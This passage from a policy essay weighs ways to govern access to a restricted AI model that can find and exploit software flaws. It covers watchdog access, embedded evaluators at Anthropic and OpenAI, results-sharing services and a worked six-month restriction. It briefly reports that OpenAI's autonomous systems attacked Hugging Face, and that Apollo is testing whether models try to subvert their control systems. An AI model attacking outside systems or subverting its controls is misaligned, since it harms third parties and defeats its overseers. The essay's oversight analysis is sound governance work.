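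Their advice differs by capability. They would make help with strategy widely available, but keep military research among a few government bodies that oversee one another. They would give hacking tools first to people who secure critical systems, "especially within AI projects and the military", before releasing them more widely. They also suggest having several people oversee the security work, or having an AI monitor those who know about a serious flaw until there is a verified patch, because someone who finds a flaw could exploit it instead of fixing it.

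Under this order, AI companies and armed forces would get the tools first, although Davidson and colleagues consider their leaders among the people most likely to attempt a coup. They partly address this by proposing that the company's group of defenders exclude executives and any employees who could plant secret loyalties in a model, but they don't propose a similar exclusion for generals.

Sharing a capability with watchdogs reduces the holders' advantage over the people who are supposed to check them. If a police model linked a defendant to a crime, the judge could appoint a neutral expert to run the same model on the same records. If small changes in the records produced a different suspect, the judge would have good reason to distrust the result. Civil society groups could also use the capability to look for software flaws before the police exploit them. Amnesty International, for example,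 helped Google identify flaws that Serbian police had used against a protester, and could look for others.

Britain has gone furthest in giving a public body this sort of access. In a written answer of 3 December 2026, the government said its AI Security Institute continues to test the world's most capable models before release (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026). But the institute depends on developers' consent. In *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, Ruberry (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a British safety institute. Both reports can be true, since a developer may submit most of its models and withhold one. A watchdog that loses access whenever a company refuses is in the position of Pettit's dominated person, even if the company usually agrees.

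Only a few more users need access, so the risk of deliberate misuse hardly changes. Theft is the greater concern, because a court office or small charity is easier to break into than Microsoft. Each party should therefore use the model on the developer's computers and never hold a copy of its weights.

### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Both companies promised independent evaluators deep access in September 2026, after OpenAI's autonomous systems had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had started work. Anthropic said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it would let evaluators see the evidence and publish their conclusions.

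*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that six METR researchers have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as the company's own risk teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. METR can publish its assessments of the company's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may then tell the public whether it considers a removal justified.

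METR's first results in November show that such access can reveal findings a company wouldn't choose to publish, but that the company can still hide much of the evidence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. However, Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

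A committee of the British House of Commons then asked for the full report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December because the missing material was commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that the committee would read the material in confidence, so commercial secrecy justified withholding it only from the public, and asked for a copy by 11 December. His distinction is a good one, and Anthropic's answer will show how much a legislature can learn when it has to rely on a company's goodwill.

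OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes their subject as the alignment of models, safeguards and monitoring systems. Each has its own task:

- Apollo Research, a nonprofit-founded evaluator, has six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that they are checking whether models try to subvert the systems that control them, and whether anyone would notice.
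- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks to judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect faults such as deception.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, is helping to monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

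Transluce works under tighter terms at OpenAI than METR does at Anthropic. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not "employee-like". Its staff can read models' unedited reasoning and use at least one model that OpenAI hasn't released, but they can't publish any results about unreleased models. OpenAI approves the individual assessors, decides on requests for more access, and can ask Transluce to remove non-public information. In return, Transluce can report which requests OpenAI refused, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board gets the full findings. Transluce takes no payment for the work.

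*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes another rule, under which Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversation with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI won't confirm something, Apollo can say so. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but thinks it falls short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objected that no assessor could read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

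None of the published assessment scopes covers who receives access to a restricted model. METR's assignment at Anthropic comes closest because it includes the company's practices, but only those for managing risk. An assessor could find that Anthropic's safeguards work and still not learn whether the company had unfairly denied a competitor access.

Extending the work to access decisions would take little effort. An assessor could take 200 rejected applications, remove the names and apply the published criteria again. If the assessor would have admitted 5% of the ordinary applicants but 40% of the developer's competitors, the developer would need to explain the difference. The assessor could publish both percentages without revealing any secrets about the model.

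### Sharing results instead of the model

Most organisations want secure software more than they want a model, so a developer or public agency can run the model itself and provide the results, either as patches for shared software or as a test of one client's network. Google has offered a similar service since 2016 with OSS-Fuzz, which feeds open-source programs unusual inputs until they fail and is free to use. In May 2025, Google said it had helped find and fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities in 1,000 projects. Anthropic's free OSS Scanner uses AI for the same purpose, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA offers free scans to local governments and utilities.

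Free security tests run by the model's operator prevent nearly as much misuse as keeping the model secret, provided that the operator checks that whoever requests a test owns the system. Otherwise an attacker could order a test of a hospital to find its weaknesses. The tests also shrink the security advantage of the states and firms that hold the model, because a hospital gets much of the benefit without needing any expertise.

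But the operator learns where each client is weak, decides whose code to scan first and can stop whenever it likes, so clients become more dependent on it. Splitting the work among several operators would reduce that problem, and so would requiring operators to delete the findings after repair. Reports also don't help much if nobody has time to act on them, and the curl team needed days just to check one batch. An operator helps maintainers more if it also pays people to check each flaw and write the patch.

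### Resilience and defensive accelerationism

A more radical proposal is to rely less on restriction. The Stimson Center, an American foreign policy think tank, argued in June that limits on access work only in the very short term. It cited an estimate that open models were six to nine months behind, and concluded that anyone would be able to get an equivalent of Mythos within a year. It added that the effort governments and companies put into export controls and reviews would not go into faster patching, better infrastructure and systems that use unusual behaviour to detect break-ins, even those that exploit unknown flaws. It also noted that the Trump administration had proposed cutting CISA's budget by $700 million for 2027.

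Stimson's argument about the deadline is strong, and it concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos. Its claim that restriction takes money from resilience is weaker. Withholding a model costs little, and Project Glasswing came with usage credits for defenders. The proposed CISA cut would have been just as harmful if Anthropic had released Mythos to everyone. Governments can pay for repairs while restricting a model, and the repairs make the restriction more valuable.

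Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave a broader version of the resilience argument in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, calling it defensive accelerationism, or d/acc. He argued that society should speed up technologies that make defence easier than attack, and should prefer those that people can use without trusting a central authority. His examples included secure software, and vaccines and air filters against pandemics. Buterin would choose tools that are safe to give to everybody, rather than limit a dangerous tool to selected users as in the differential access framework.

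Both proposals face the objection that repair is slow and that open tools also help attackers. How much this matters depends on the tool. Programmers can fix flaws like the false message length described earlier one by one as they are found, or they can write the program in a memory-safe language such as Rust, which normally stops it from writing outside its own memory. Rust is almost no help to attackers, because it can't make someone else's program less safe.

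Google began writing new parts of Android in memory-safe languages, and reported that the share of Android's vulnerabilities due to memory errors fell from 76% in 2019 to 24% in 2024. This is good evidence that prevention works but takes years. Phones that no longer get updates don't benefit.

The objection applies much more strongly to openly published tools that find software flaws. In 2025 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of a contest for AI systems that find and patch flaws automatically. The systems found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in open-source software and patched 61%, and the teams agreed to publish their systems. A small company can now use one to check its own code, but a criminal can also use one to look for flaws in other people's software. The criminal only needs to find flaws, and doesn't have to wait for anyone to install a patch.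 Publishing such systems is still defensible if better attack tools are already available, but publishing a model well ahead of everything public would give away the defenders' head start.

In a follow-up essay in January 2025, Buterin suggested that governments might need a way to cut the world's computing power sharply for a year or two if a catastrophe seemed close. Large AI chips would run only if they received weekly signatures from several international bodies. The same signatures would cover every chip, so nobody could switch off only one company's chips. Such a system would stop defenders along with attackers, which makes it a bad way to handle a model that can hack. But because it couldn't single anyone out, it would be much harder to use against a critic than a list like Annex A.

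### Comparing the arrangements

| Arrangement | Misuse it still prevents | Premise it weakens | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public criteria, reasons and appeals | Nearly all | Holders control entry | Slower decisions; applicants learn what to fake |
| Access for anyone who passes a test | Much less than a short list | Holders control entry; outsiders can't catch up | More accounts to steal; identity records |
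| Expiry date | Nearly all until the date | Outsiders can't catch up | Functions may open before safeguards are ready |
| Access for courts, legislatures and civil society | Nearly all | Holders have an advantage over their watchdogs | More targets for thieves |
| Embedded assessors | All | None yet; entry if they reviewed access decisions | Companies can remove evidence |
| Results instead of the model | Nearly all | Holders have an advantage in security | The operator learns clients' weaknesses |
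| Open protective technology | Depends on the tool | Outsiders can't catch up or leave | Years of work |

No arrangement in the table directly stops holders from using their advantage to gain more power. Contract law, competition law and limits on police powers would have to do that.

### A six-month restriction, worked through

Suppose a developer has a model that finds and exploits flaws much better than any public one. On 1 January it gives 200 organisations access under published criteria. It also gives one seat to a technical office that works for the legislature and another to a digital-rights group. The restriction ends on 1 July unless an independent panel renews it. The panel must consider each function separately, and each renewal can last no more than three months.

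A security firm with four employees applies for access in January. The developer rejects it because its staff sign in with passwords alone. The firm buys security keys, applies again and gets it by February. If the developer had chosen its partners by invitation, the firm might have waited until July without learning what was wrong.

The digital-rights group scans a messaging app that journalists use, finds a flaw that would let spyware in, and tells the app's maker. An intelligence agency might have kept the flaw secret if it had been the only one looking. The technical office tests the parliament's own network. In June it also runs the restricted model and the best open-weight model on the same 100 exploit tasks, so legislators don't have to rely on the developer's claims about the gap between them. If the restricted model completes 78 tasks and the open-weight model completes 75, the panel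 has little reason to renew the restriction, but it would have a good reason if the open-weight model completed only 40.

The two extra seats raise the chance of a disastrous attack by about 0.002 percentage points, based on the figures in the earlier illustration. That is a small added risk, but it is an average, and a thief who stole the group's account could do more damage.

Several abuses remain possible, including the use of overlapping restrictions. If the developer releases a better model every three months and restricts each for six, then on 1 October the public gets the April model while the partners get the October one. Each restriction expires on time, but outsiders are always two models behind. The panel could limit this by refusing to restrict any function that an already public model performs about as well, but the partners would still stay ahead if each new model were a real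 improvement.

A large security vendor among the 200 can sign clients to three-year contracts in the spring, before its competitors catch up. The criteria could require members to let these clients leave without a penalty after July. Officials who dislike an applicant could also ask the developer to delay its decision, since a delay doesn't count as a refusal. Letting applicants appeal after 30 days without an answer would help.

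The seats for watchdogs are vulnerable too. If the developer picks the digital-rights group, it may choose a friendly one, and it could see from its usage logs which spyware the group is investigating. A legislature can also shut down its own expert office. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 and gave both parties equal seats on its board, but cut off its funding in 1995 after a new majority took over.

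The six months begin only when the first partner gets the model. Before that, the developer's own staff might use it for half a year without anyone outside knowing that a restriction existed. An embedded assessor could report the date of first use, but only if its agreement let it publish findings about unreleased models. Transluce's agreement with OpenAI does not allow this.
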